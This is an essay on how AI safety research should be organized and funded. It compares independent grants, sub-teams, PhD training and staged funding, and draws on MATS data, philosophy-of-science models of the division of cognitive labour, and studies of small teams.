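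People in established teams may not share many more assumptions than independent researchers do. The publication Transformer describes a field in which researchers and funders live and work in the same few places, often in the same buildings, and mistake group opinion for truth. One of its examples is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed that rush to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. An independent researcher who is funded by those grantmakers and posts on the same forums is under much the same influence as an employee.

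There is also some evidence of real disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do, and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. The sample is small, and people who disagree about the risks may still run similar experiments.

Employers can also narrow the choice of projects more directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. This is one anonymous account of one company. Another company researcher reported a great deal of freedom but thought this experience was probably unusual. Restrictions also vary by team. Anthropic's interpretability team generally doesn't collaborate with outsiders, while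 its alignment science team collaborates more widely.

Companies may also draw safety researchers into capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. One forum commenter thought this had happened to many former alignment researchers. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies. Both claims can be true, because Kidd seems to classify people by their job, while the commenter classifies them by the effect of their work and may count some official safety work as capabilities work.

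Companies also take people from other established teams. Nanda thinks Anthropic has had a "massive negative" effect on the supply of technical safety talent elsewhere, and that his own employer, Google DeepMind, has probably had a moderate one. Non-profits can lose experienced leads this way, leaving fewer people to supervise newcomers. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), a career guide whose editors had grown more concerned about these companies over the previous year, concludes that whether to work at one depends on the role, the company and the person.

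Most of these objections apply to companies rather than to teams. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that most promising agendas began outside the frontier companies, which adopted them once they looked promising. Its most recent example is AI control, which tries to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. Redwood Research pioneered AI control when it already had experienced researchers and several years of work behind it. The example is a good reason to doubt that companies produce the best new ideas, but it gives little support to newcomers working alone.

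Many people in the field believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organization. One forum commenter disagreed and thought that independent researchers and very small organizations produce most of the best work. The commenter conceded that many independents never get anywhere and that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but considered much of that output harmful. The commenter gave no count to support this opinion, and two of the named examples were Redwood and the Alignment Research Center, when each had three or four researchers. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had previously worked at OpenAI. Small groups under experienced leads may well do the best work in the field, but a MATS fellow on her first grant would not be leading such a group.

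### Sub-teams under existing organizations

Another way to combine new directions with supervision is to start new groups inside existing organizations. The commenter under *There should be more AI safety orgs* who worried about leaks and reckless decisions proposed sub-teams that would answer fully to the parent organization's leaders and have only limited access to dangerous information. The same commenter thought that more independent organizations would also mean more conflict between them and more mental health crises.

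Such a group could also use the parent's code, computing power and administration, and its lead could ask an experienced colleague for advice. It would not need to raise its own money or build a reputation from nothing. If the idea failed, its members could move to another project in the same building, and somebody there would remember why. This would remove much of the fellow's personal risk in pursuing a new agenda.

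The parent's full control is the weakness, because its leaders will probably let a sub-team pursue only agendas they find plausible, and an unusual agenda may need people who disagree with them about what is plausible. An organization could address this by letting a sub-team choose its own direction for a fixed period while controlling only its spending and publication. Few seem to offer anything like this. Another commenter on the post was surprised at how few organizations hire people to develop unusual agendas, and could name only FAR.AI, a research organization that seemed small.

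Some people want much larger efforts than any present team could manage, with billion-dollar budgets and the world's best machine learning researchers. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the American program set up in 2020 to get covid vaccines into use quickly. An effort of that size would need large organizations, and no collection of one-year grants could replace them. But Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once, built on different technologies, because nobody knew which would work.

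## The case for training first and independence by stages

People who favor training first mostly agree that the field needs new agendas and that many of them will fail. But they doubt that a researcher should start one straight out of a training program or get all the money at once. A newcomer can learn from experienced people now and pursue her own agenda in a few years, and a funder can pay for the first six months of a new idea before deciding about the rest.

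### Who should work alone

Marius Hobbhahn described the difficulty of working alone in *Some advice on independent research* (2022), a year before he called for many more organizations. An independent researcher has to choose a direction, do the research, keep to a schedule and catch her own mistakes. If she can do all that, an existing institution will often want to hire her. If she can't, her work probably won't be very good unless she is unusually talented or has found a mentor. So it seems that almost nobody should do independent research.

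Hobbhahn thought there were many exceptions. People with research experience can do a safety project on the side, or while moving from another field. Some people have an agenda that no existing group is pursuing. Some don't want a full-time job, and others want to live in a particular place or keep complete freedom over their work. There may also be too few jobs for everyone who could do them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, commented that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move to another city and few organizations would hire him remotely.

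Most of these exceptions concern the researcher's life or the state of the job market. Only one, having an agenda that nobody else is pursuing, is a reason to expect more valuable research outside an institution. Hobbhahn gave John Wentworth as an example and thought Neel Nanda was on a similar path. He also thought such researchers should eventually start mentoring, because an agenda new and good enough to win a grant probably deserves more than one person.

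Hobbhahn expected the typical independent grant to go much worse. A funder approves a plausible proposal, and the researcher makes some early progress. Then she runs into obstacles and narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious, and settles on one small question. As the money runs out, she publishes something unfinished. Others encourage her, but she is dissatisfied and moves on. Hobbhahn worried that the field would offer independent research to everyone established institutions had no room for, and that bad experiences would drive some of them away for good.

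When he advised people who were considering independent research, many realized that they really wanted to learn the existing work and replicate some of it. One commenter had instead tried to do something entirely original at the start. The commenter got useful feedback but didn't know enough to tell which ideas were new or which parts would be hard. They became discouraged and put off further work for a long time.

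### Where to train

Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, thinks a good doctoral program is usually a better place to train future research leads than an established team. He makes the argument in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), which he wrote with Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan. Testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced supervisor can often see at once whether it is promising. A student who brings her supervisor one idea a week therefore gets feedback on about twenty-five ideas in the time a solo researcher needs to test one. She also hears the supervisor's reasons, and in time she may find good reasons to disagree.

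Solo researchers rarely have anyone to do this for them. Gleave thinks that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. He makes a partial exception for fields like mechanistic interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly and the lack of a mentor may matter less.

He also doubts that jobs are a good way to become a lead. An engineer at a company or a research non-profit learns to run experiments, often faster than a student would, but usually tests ideas that someone else chose. Someone who plans to join a team first and branch out later may therefore spend years running other people's experiments without learning to choose her own. Gleave and colleagues suggest that such a job can be a good way to spend a year or two before a PhD.

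A PhD also has stages. In Gleave's plan, the student first works on other people's ideas while learning to run a project. After a year or two she works more on her own ideas, and later tries to combine them into an agenda. Three to five years of funding gives her time to try at least two risky agendas, if her supervisor allows it.

The biggest drawback of training first is the time it takes. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. He says this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, and much better to someone who expects it in ten. A MATS fellow who began a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish around 2032. She would then have about a year as a trained lead before 2033, the date Hobbhahn uses for planning.

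But those five years need not be lost. One commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* pointed out that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, which can be safety research. Another suggested that a PhD might make someone's research three times as good, so doing it for half as long would still be worthwhile. That would yield 1.5 times as much value, but the threefold improvement is a guess.

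Gleave admits several other drawbacks. Supervisors vary a lot, and the mental health of doctoral students is notoriously bad, though he suspects it may be as bad among independent researchers. People who leave industry jobs for a PhD take a massive pay cut. Academic training also teaches students little about how to judge whether a result would matter for safety, so they have to learn that from workshops, internships or colleagues elsewhere.

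He believes PhDs have a better track record than the alternatives, but gives no figures. He observes that most research leads at industry laboratories have a PhD. This is weak evidence about the training, because PhD programs select able people and laboratories may prefer applicants with the degree. It doesn't show how the same people would have developed in a good job.

### Paying in two steps

Staged funding applies the same caution to money. The funder makes a small first grant and adds a larger one only if a review finds promise.

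A funder with $4 million to spend on new agendas could fully fund eight that cost $500,000 each. If each fully funded agenda has a 5% chance of a major success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%.

The funder could instead start twenty agendas with $100,000 each, using half the budget, and then give five of them another $400,000 each after a review. If the review keeps 80% of the agendas that would succeed with full funding, each of the twenty has a 4% chance of getting full funding and succeeding. The chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. If the reviewers pick five at random, they keep only a quarter of the potential successes, and the chance falls to 22%, well below the chance with eight full grants and no review.

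| Use of $4 million | Potential successes the review keeps | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agendas in full | No review | 34% |
| Twenty started, five continued | 100% | 64% |
| Twenty started, five continued | 80% | 56% |
| Twenty started, five continued | 41% | 34% |
| Twenty started, five continued | 25% (random choice) | 22% |

To break even, reviewers have to keep about 41% of the potential successes while turning down three out of four agendas. Continuing more agendas would remove most of the benefit. A funder that continued 80% of its first grants could afford to start only nine agendas with the same $4 million. Even if its reviewers never dropped a potential success, the chance of at least one success would be 37%.

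The example assumes that reviewers keep or drop each potential success independently, but real reviewers may share a blind spot. If there is an 80% chance that they recognize every potential success and a 20% chance that they recognize none, the 56% falls to 51%. The example also leaves out the reviewers' time and assumes that $500,000 paid in two parts does as much good as the same sum paid at once. That may be optimistic, since a researcher who isn't sure of her second grant will probably spend part of the first one looking for a job.

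The British research agency ARIA tried a much larger version. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which describes a program to build AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees, the agency funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. It planned to then give one non-profit £18 million, but cancelled that part of the program. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the program's director explained that the agency had come to seem unlikely to select any team, because many of the capabilities it wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

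The second decision point was valuable here because it let ARIA avoid an £18 million commitment it no longer believed in. But the director's reason had little to do with the quality of the teams. A researcher on a first-stage grant runs the same risk of being refused further funding even if her work is good.

### What a reviewer can tell after six months

The best available evidence on early judgments comes from MATS, whose fellows write a research plan during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, compares reviewers' scores for these plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The scores' correlation with later publications was close to zero in all three.

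In a simple model of the choice facing the funder with $4 million, review scores and the true merit of the agendas both follow bell curves, the top 5% in merit are the potential successes, and the funder continues the top quarter by score. If the correlation between score and merit is 0.23, the review would keep about 43% of the potential successes, barely above the break-even. At 0.06 it would keep 29%, hardly better than the 25% expected from a lottery. Keeping 80% would take a correlation of about 0.65.

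This probably makes early review look worse than it is. The fellows had already passed a strict selection, and it is harder to rank people who are all good. The reviewers were also judging a plan, while a funder would have six months of work to look at. And the mentors' ratings are a poor measure of merit. MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression of the fellow explains 60 to 70% of the variation in these ratings.

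Mentors don't seem to distinguish much between fellows when they recommend funding either. In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how enthusiastic they were about each fellow continuing, and they answered at least 7 out of 10 for 94% of fellows. A funder who relied on such endorsements would find it very hard to choose five agendas out of twenty.

Publications come too late to help. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that only 12 of 87 fellows from a recent cohort had a paper after about six months, while 57 of 75 from an earlier cohort had one after about two years.

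A reviewer could look for more specific signs, such as a testable prediction that follows from the agenda but not from other views. The fellow with the lie-detecting probe might predict that it will catch a model lying about topics absent from the probe's training data, and a reviewer could check this in a week. Another sign is a result that someone outside the project already uses, such as a dataset or a proof. Outside use is harder to fake than a good presentation, but six months is a short time for others to notice a new agenda, and they will notice a fashionable one sooner.

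A clear reason for stopping should also count in a researcher's favor. If the fellow shows that her probe only recognizes topics, the funder can end the project and still back her next idea. Hobbhahn advises independent researchers to commit from the start to publishing their results, even if nothing worked. To decide when to stop, he asks himself how likely more exploration is to change his final decision. Researchers will answer that question more honestly if they won't lose their income by stopping.

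All of these signs are easier to find in experimental work. Someone still trying to frame the problem may have only notes and a better question to show after six months. A reviewer who knows the area well might recognize that the question is better, but reviewers could easily disagree.

### Arrangements between a job and a solo grant

Several existing arrangements give newcomers some independence before they have to manage everything themselves. MATS's extension comes close to the first grant in the example. It provides $8,000 a month for compute on top of the stipend, so six months cost about $94,000, excluding mentors and offices. But the extension is much less selective than the example requires, which makes sense for a training program meant to give most people time to finish what they began.

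For the spring 2024 extension, MATS required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and money from an outside funder. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Mentors usually met with these fellows less often than before, and research managers helped them plan their work and write papers. About 75% published their results in some form, although MATS's follow-up survey reached only 18 people. Equal numbers said their output was below, about the same as, and above their original goals. These results are better than Hobbhahn expected from a typical solo grant, but the fellows had also passed two rounds of selection.

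Catalyze Impact, which helps people start organizations, also used stages in the incubator pilot it ran in London in the winter of 2024 to 2025. According to its *AI Safety Incubation Program*, participants first worked together online for several weeks to find out whether they would make good co-founders. Those who continued went on to build their organizations in London, with advisers, introductions to funders and a stipend on request. Catalyze Impact reports more than 200 applicants and 11 organizations. Participants said the program had either made their organization possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months. These estimates may be too high, because participants had to guess what would have happened without the program, and people who have just received help tend to be generous.

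A new group can also operate under a larger charity, called a fiscal sponsor, which receives its grants and handles much of the administration. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com, lists several. Rethink Priorities supports new projects so they can concentrate on their main work, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works mainly with university groups, and SparkWell offers non-profit projects a temporary home while they test an idea. These sponsors don't usually supervise research, so a researcher still needs a mentor. FAR.AI comes closer to providing both administrative support and supervision, since it is a research organization that aims to develop new agendas.

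Shared offices offer some of the everyday criticism that solo researchers lack. Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London house people who work on AI safety for many different employers or for none. Someone at the next desk might ask the fellow whether her probe only recognizes topics, though nobody there has a duty to read her work. Of the spring 2024 fellows who signed up for LISA, only 58% came regularly, and almost half of the whole cohort worked remotely.

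*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes such offices for more cities, which would help people like Byrnes who don't want to move. Its author also hopes for more variety of opinion, and notes that researchers in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area already have different priorities. But the author concedes that people may gain more from working in the same few places, and that anyone able to set up a good office could do other very valuable work instead.

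### Familiar ideas

Incubators may favor familiar ideas. Founders tend to choose topics that already have funding, skilled people and jobs, since those are the easiest to build an organization around. If an incubator makes every organization a little easier to start, the easy ones will still come first. To get unusual agendas, it would have to spend much more effort on them, for example by working for months with a founder whose idea is promising but hard to explain.

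It would also have to avoid being guided too much by its own measures of success. Nobody can quickly tell whether an alignment organization is reducing risk, so an incubator has to measure other things. Catalyze Impact's 2025 job advertisement for a program lead listed participant satisfaction, funding results and organizational impact as the outcomes to measure. The first two are easy to count, but participants and funders may both prefer ideas they already understand. Refine was a small exception.

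Short grants have a similar effect on the researchers themselves. If the fellow has six months of funding and needs visible results to get more, she has good reason to pick a project that will produce some. The strange idea she applied with may turn into an extension of somebody else's agenda. Funders could prevent this by guaranteeing people's income for two years and reviewing only the money for their projects. At MATS's extension stipend, however, two years for twenty people would cost about $3.7 million, nearly the whole budget in the example. A funder who wants unusual agendas may therefore have to start fewer of them and wait longer before judging them.

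## Models of when a research community gains from spreading out

Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of how a research community should divide itself among rival approaches. In some, an approach's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, whereas the fifty-bet calculation gave every project a fixed chance. In others, researchers have to learn how good each approach is as they go. Nobody built these models for AI alignment, and they are too simple to settle what any real field should do, but they help identify which facts about a field would favor spreading out.

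### Two methods and a hundred researchers

In 1774, almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804, Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that a single experiment in 1787 changed the odds from 51–49 in favor of phlogiston to 51–49 in favor of Lavoisier. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch at once. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but both before and after the switch, nobody works on the other theory, which has a 49% chance of being right.

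Kitcher then considers a simpler problem, in which chemists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. Each method has a return function, which gives the probability that the method succeeds if n people work on it.

Suppose 100 researchers can each work on method A or method B. If n people work on a method, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) for A and 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)) for B. A's chance can't exceed 60% and B's can't exceed 30%, however many people join. Each extra person also adds less than the one before. Twenty people bring either method 63% of the way to its ceiling, and sixty bring it 95% of the way.

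If all 100 work on A, the chance of success is 0.60. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, A's chance is 0.57 and B's is 0.26. The chance that both fail is 0.43 × 0.74, or 0.32, which leaves a 0.68 chance of at least one success. The last 40 people would have added less than three percentage points to A's chance, so they do more good on B, even though B is only half as promising.

This calculation treats the two methods as independent. Kitcher instead assumed that they can't both succeed, which makes the algebra easier because the two chances add up, here to 0.83. Under that assumption, his formula gives a best split of 57 people on A and 43 on B.

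Even with these returns, a community of fewer than about 14 people should put everyone on A under Kitcher's assumption, and one of fewer than about 25 should do so if the methods are independent. If B's ceiling were 3% instead of 30%, Kitcher's threshold would rise to about 60. A very small field therefore has a good reason to concentrate on its best idea, but that reason gets weaker as the field grows.

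### Critical mass

Now suppose that neither method works with fewer than 80 people. Then neither an even split nor the 60–40 split that looked best before gives the community any chance of success. The community should put all 100 people on A.

Kitcher considered a more gradual version, in which returns rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off once a method has enough people. The table applies his curve to the same two methods, assuming that each reaches its full effect at 80 people and that the two are independent.

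| How returns grow | 100 on A | 80 on A, 20 on B | 60 on A, 40 on B | 50 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest at the start | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Slow start, full effect at 80 people | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Nothing below 80 people | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods' ceilings are the same in every row, so the shape of the returns alone determines whether an even split is nearly the best choice or the worst. Community size also matters. If the minimum were 40 people instead of 80, the 60–40 split would again give 0.68.

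Returns can also fall when too many people work on one method, a point Kitcher credits to the philosopher Stephen Stich. Kitcher gives the example of field researchers who crowd around sensitive animals and disturb the behavior they came to observe. This would be another reason to divide researchers among methods.

### Researchers who choose for themselves

In most fields nobody assigns people to methods, so Kitcher also asked which methods researchers would choose on their own. If each picks the more promising method, everyone chooses A. Suppose instead that they all want a prize for the discovery, and that everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 100 people on A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to B would have a 1.5% chance. Researchers would keep switching until 72 were on A and 28 on B, when nobody could gain by moving.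 The community's chance of success is then 0.68 again, so ambition can produce a good division of labor that would not arise if everyone just picked the more promising method.

Ambition doesn't spread researchers out when a method needs a critical mass. If B needs forty people, a lone researcher who switches to it gives up her chance of the prize for nothing, so everyone stays on A. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, where a director can move forty people to B at once. In such a field, a funder would achieve little by paying individuals to leave the dominant approach one at a time, and would have to pay for whole groups.

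Kitcher also returned to rival theories, where working on the wrong one can waste everyone's effort. Suppose the community gains 1 if everyone develops the true theory and loses 1 if everyone develops the false one. If the odds are 55 to 45, putting everyone on the more likely theory is worth 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, on average. A divided community makes slower progress but may find out which theory is true. If finding out is worth 0.5, dividing is better whenever the chance of finding out exceeds 20%. At odds of 90 to 10, putting everyone on the more likely theory is worth 0.80, while dividing is worth at most 0.5. The argument for variety is strongest when researchers can barely tell which approach is better.

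### Trying both, then choosing

These calculations all assume that the community cannot change how it divides its researchers partway through. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 for starting several development efforts in parallel and cutting them back as information arrives, which is also the idea behind staged funding.

This could help a lot where methods need a critical mass. Suppose again that carrying out either method takes at least 80 people, but that ten people on each can find out within a year whether it is workable. A has a 0.6 probability of being workable and B, independently, has a 0.3 probability. After the year, the community puts everyone on A if A is workable and on B otherwise. Its chance of success is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72, compared with 0.60 if it commits to A from the start.

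As with staged grants, the gain depends on how much the trial reveals. If it never leads the community to reject A wrongly but detects only half the cases in which A is a dead end, the chance is 0.66. If it detects none, the community has only lost time. So small groups that could never finish the work themselves may still be worth funding if they learn something about whether a larger effort would succeed.

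### Learning from other people's results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's prospects in advance. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studies researchers who have to discover them, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his main illustration, doctors know how often an old treatment works, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better. She then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, following Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

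Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if all the doctors give up on the new treatment, they will never learn that it was better.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that the new treatment is better. The two who are above 50% try it. The treatment is better, but both get results that count slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. If all four share their results, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four are now below 50%, so nobody tries it again. But if the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

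He then simulated three kinds of network, with 10,000 runs for each size. In a cycle, each researcher hears only from the two people next to her. A wheel adds one central researcher who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The cycle was the most likely to settle on the better treatment but took longest. The complete network was the quickest and the least reliable, and the wheel fell between the two in both speed and reliability.

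Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among those with six, the proportion of possible links in use predicted reliability better than any other common measure. Unlucky results discourage everybody at once in a dense network, but in a sparse one a few people don't see them and continue with the new treatment. Their later results can persuade the others to try it again. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network.

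This is not an argument for working in isolation, because every researcher in Zollman's cycle is still indirectly connected to all the others. Zollman also warns against breaking a network into separate pieces. A grantee who neither publishes nor reads other people's work would be outside the network.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman later found another way to keep people from agreeing too soon. If they start with strong opinions, a few bad results won't change their minds, even when everyone shares all their results. But strong opinions combined with sparse communication can keep them divided forever. The community needs disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) makes a similar point about the harm done when a field is slow to agree on a successful theory.

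### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman believed that sparse networks would be more reliable whatever the model's parameter values. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran his simulations with many other values and found that the advantage often disappeared.

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. The difference is so small that the new treatment would succeed less than half the time in about 46% of these batches. If its true success rate were 52.5%, this would happen in only about 5% of batches. For groups of ten, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the sparse network's advantage was already below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and was gone when it was 52.5%.

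Larger groups also benefit less from sparse communication, because they collect enough data for unlucky results to average out quickly. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a week, the complete network would take about five months and the cycle about 38 years.

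Sparse communication helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the group is small and each researcher has little data. A young field could easily meet all three conditions. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that sharing less data would be an odd response to a shortage of good data. They would rather have some people keep testing the less popular option, or have the field demand more evidence before it drops a theory.

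Other assumptions can reverse Zollman's result. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model in which researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, the complete network does better than the cycle. Dense networks also do better in a model where some participants are biased and try to persuade others of their view.

Researchers can also change how they respond when others find better approaches. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, researchers who learn of several approaches better than their own pick one of them, not necessarily the best. A fully connected group that behaves this way can outperform a very sparsely connected group whose members always copy the best approach they see. Funders could have a similar effect by supporting several approaches while everyone reads everyone else's results.

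Real examples of too much communication among researchers seem to be rare. Philosophers often cite stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on acid for decades before accepting that bacteria cause most of them. In the usual account, one influential 1950s study by Eddy Palmer persuaded everyone to drop the bacterial theory too early. But medical publications from the preceding decade suggest that researchers had already abandoned it.

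### Mavericks and followers

Both Kitcher's and Zollman's researchers choose between two known options. A field without an agreed method also has to find options that nobody has thought of. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, model this as a search across a landscape. Each of its 10,201 squares represents one approach to a topic, which combines a question, instruments, methods and background theory. The height of a square represents the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Researchers start in the flat part and know only the squares they have visited, though some also know the adjacent squares.

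Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of researcher. Controls ignore everybody else and try to move uphill. Followers look for higher neighboring squares that someone has already visited. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

Groups of ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking 6,075 steps on average when they succeeded. Groups of ten followers never found both. Groups of ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs and needed 80 steps on average. Large groups of mavericks also explored more of the two hills. Four hundred mavericks visited 90% of the worthwhile squares within 200 steps, while 400 followers had visited 17% after 1,000 steps. Many of the followers were walking in circles along their own or each other's tracks.

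Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile squares visited from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon attribute part of the gain to followers who got unstuck when a maverick passed by. They conclude that the best community probably has many followers and a few mavericks, because mavericks can borrow less from others and so need more resources. But they added this difference in resources after the simulations, in which a community made up entirely of mavericks does best. The simulations therefore can't show how many mavericks a community should have.

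### Errors in the code

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in how the original program implemented two of the three search rules. According to the published description, controls should walk through the flat areas in a more or less straight line, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time.

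Alexander and colleagues also tried two rules that need no information about other researchers. One kind of researcher walks in a straight line and ignores the hills. The other wanders at random until it reaches a hill and then climbs. Both were far quicker than the original controls.

| Ten researchers of one kind | Runs that found both peaks | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, as originally programmed | 95% | 6,075 |
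| Followers, as originally programmed | 0% | – |
| Straight-line walkers | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Random walkers | 98.9% | 249 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |

Mavericks are still the fastest on these figures, but their lead over researchers who ignore everyone else is much smaller than it first appeared. Alexander and colleagues argue that the apparent benefits of mixing different kinds of researcher came largely from the programming errors, and that groups of a single kind can sometimes do better than mixed ones. They also found that on more rugged landscapes, with many peaks of different heights, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, and researchers may have no way of knowing whether those circumstances hold.

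Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, criticizes Weisberg and Muldoon's model on different grounds. She calls the two types explorers, who try new approaches, and extractors, who develop approaches that have already proved fruitful. A field seems to need both, but Weisberg and Muldoon's model suggests that everyone should explore. Thoma attributes this result to implausible modeling choices. In her own landscape model, the two types benefit from each other, but only under some conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mixture of types helps only when the problem is difficult enough. Rosenstock and colleagues found much the same about sparse networks, using quite different models.

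The landscape models give only weak support to the idea that a field should fund more mavericks. Their results depend on the search rules and the shape of the landscape, and nobody knows what the landscape of possible approaches to alignment looks like.

### What the models assume

| Model | Communication | Skill | Team returns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher | Everyone knows each method's prospects | Everyone is equally able | Depend on the curve the modeler chooses | Researchers learn nothing new about the methods along the way |
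| Trying both, then choosing | Trial results reach everyone | Everyone is equally able | Trials need few people, full efforts need many | The trial is short |
| Zollman | Researchers pass every result to their contacts | Everyone runs equally good trials | More people only means more data | The group can take as long as it needs |
| Weisberg and Muldoon | Followers and mavericks can see which nearby approaches others have tried | Everyone can carry out any approach | A team has no advantage over a person | Every step takes equally long and costs nothing |

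The assumption that researchers are equally skilled fits alignment badly. Kitcher acknowledges leaving out differences in talent, and in alignment these may matter more than the number of researchers. If each approach needs its own experienced lead, a hundred researchers with only one such lead can pursue only one approach, regardless of the shape of the return curves.

The size of the critical mass is also unknown. By the 2025 count, about 600 people worked in technical AI safety. That is enough for 75 agendas if each needs eight people to have a real chance, but only three if each needs 200. The minimum is probably much lower for theoretical work than for work that involves training large models.

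Zollman's assumption about time is reasonable for a problem that can wait. If very capable AI may arrive within a few years, a small gain in reliability could easily be worth less than the years spent getting it. A short deadline also makes early trials more attractive if they are quick, but less attractive if a new agenda takes several years to show any promise.

All of these models also assume that researchers can recognize success. Kitcher's chemists can tell whether a proposed structure is correct, Zollman's doctors see whether their patients recover, and Weisberg and Muldoon's researchers learn the value of an approach as soon as they try it. Alignment researchers can test a method on today's models, but the result may not hold for much more capable ones. More researchers and more varied approaches would produce more candidate methods, but the field would still need a way to tell which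 ones work.

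## Evidence from other sciences on small teams and dispersed funding

The models rest on assumptions about how results depend on team size and the division of effort. Researchers have tried to measure both relationships in older sciences, using data on millions of papers and thousands of grants. Most of these studies judge success by citations, or references from later papers, but a much-cited paper isn't always correct or useful. A bet can be small, dispersed, long-term or made by inexperienced people, and evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others.

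### Small teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) used more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to test whether small teams are more likely to start new directions. The final version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and covers more than 65 million.

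The main measure was the disruption index. Suppose a new paper cites two earlier works. Of ten later papers, six cite the new paper but neither earlier work, two cite the new paper and at least one of the earlier works, and two cite only the earlier works. The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total, or (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. It ranges from 1, when every later paper cites the new paper and none cites its sources, to −1, when every later paper cites both the new paper and at least one of its sources.

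Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show the difference. Most later papers that cite Bak and colleagues' model of self-organized criticality don't cite the work it built on. But papers that cite Davis and colleagues' 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter near absolute zero, nearly always cite its predecessors too. Wu and colleagues call the first kind of work disruptive and the second developmental. Developmental work can be very good. Davis's paper, for example, earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize.

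As teams grew from one to fifty members, measured disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. Part of the pattern arises because different people do different kinds of science, but almost two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists on larger and smaller teams. John Walsh, who studies science policy, pointed out to The Conversation that the effect appears even between one and ten people, the range that matters for most alignment groups.

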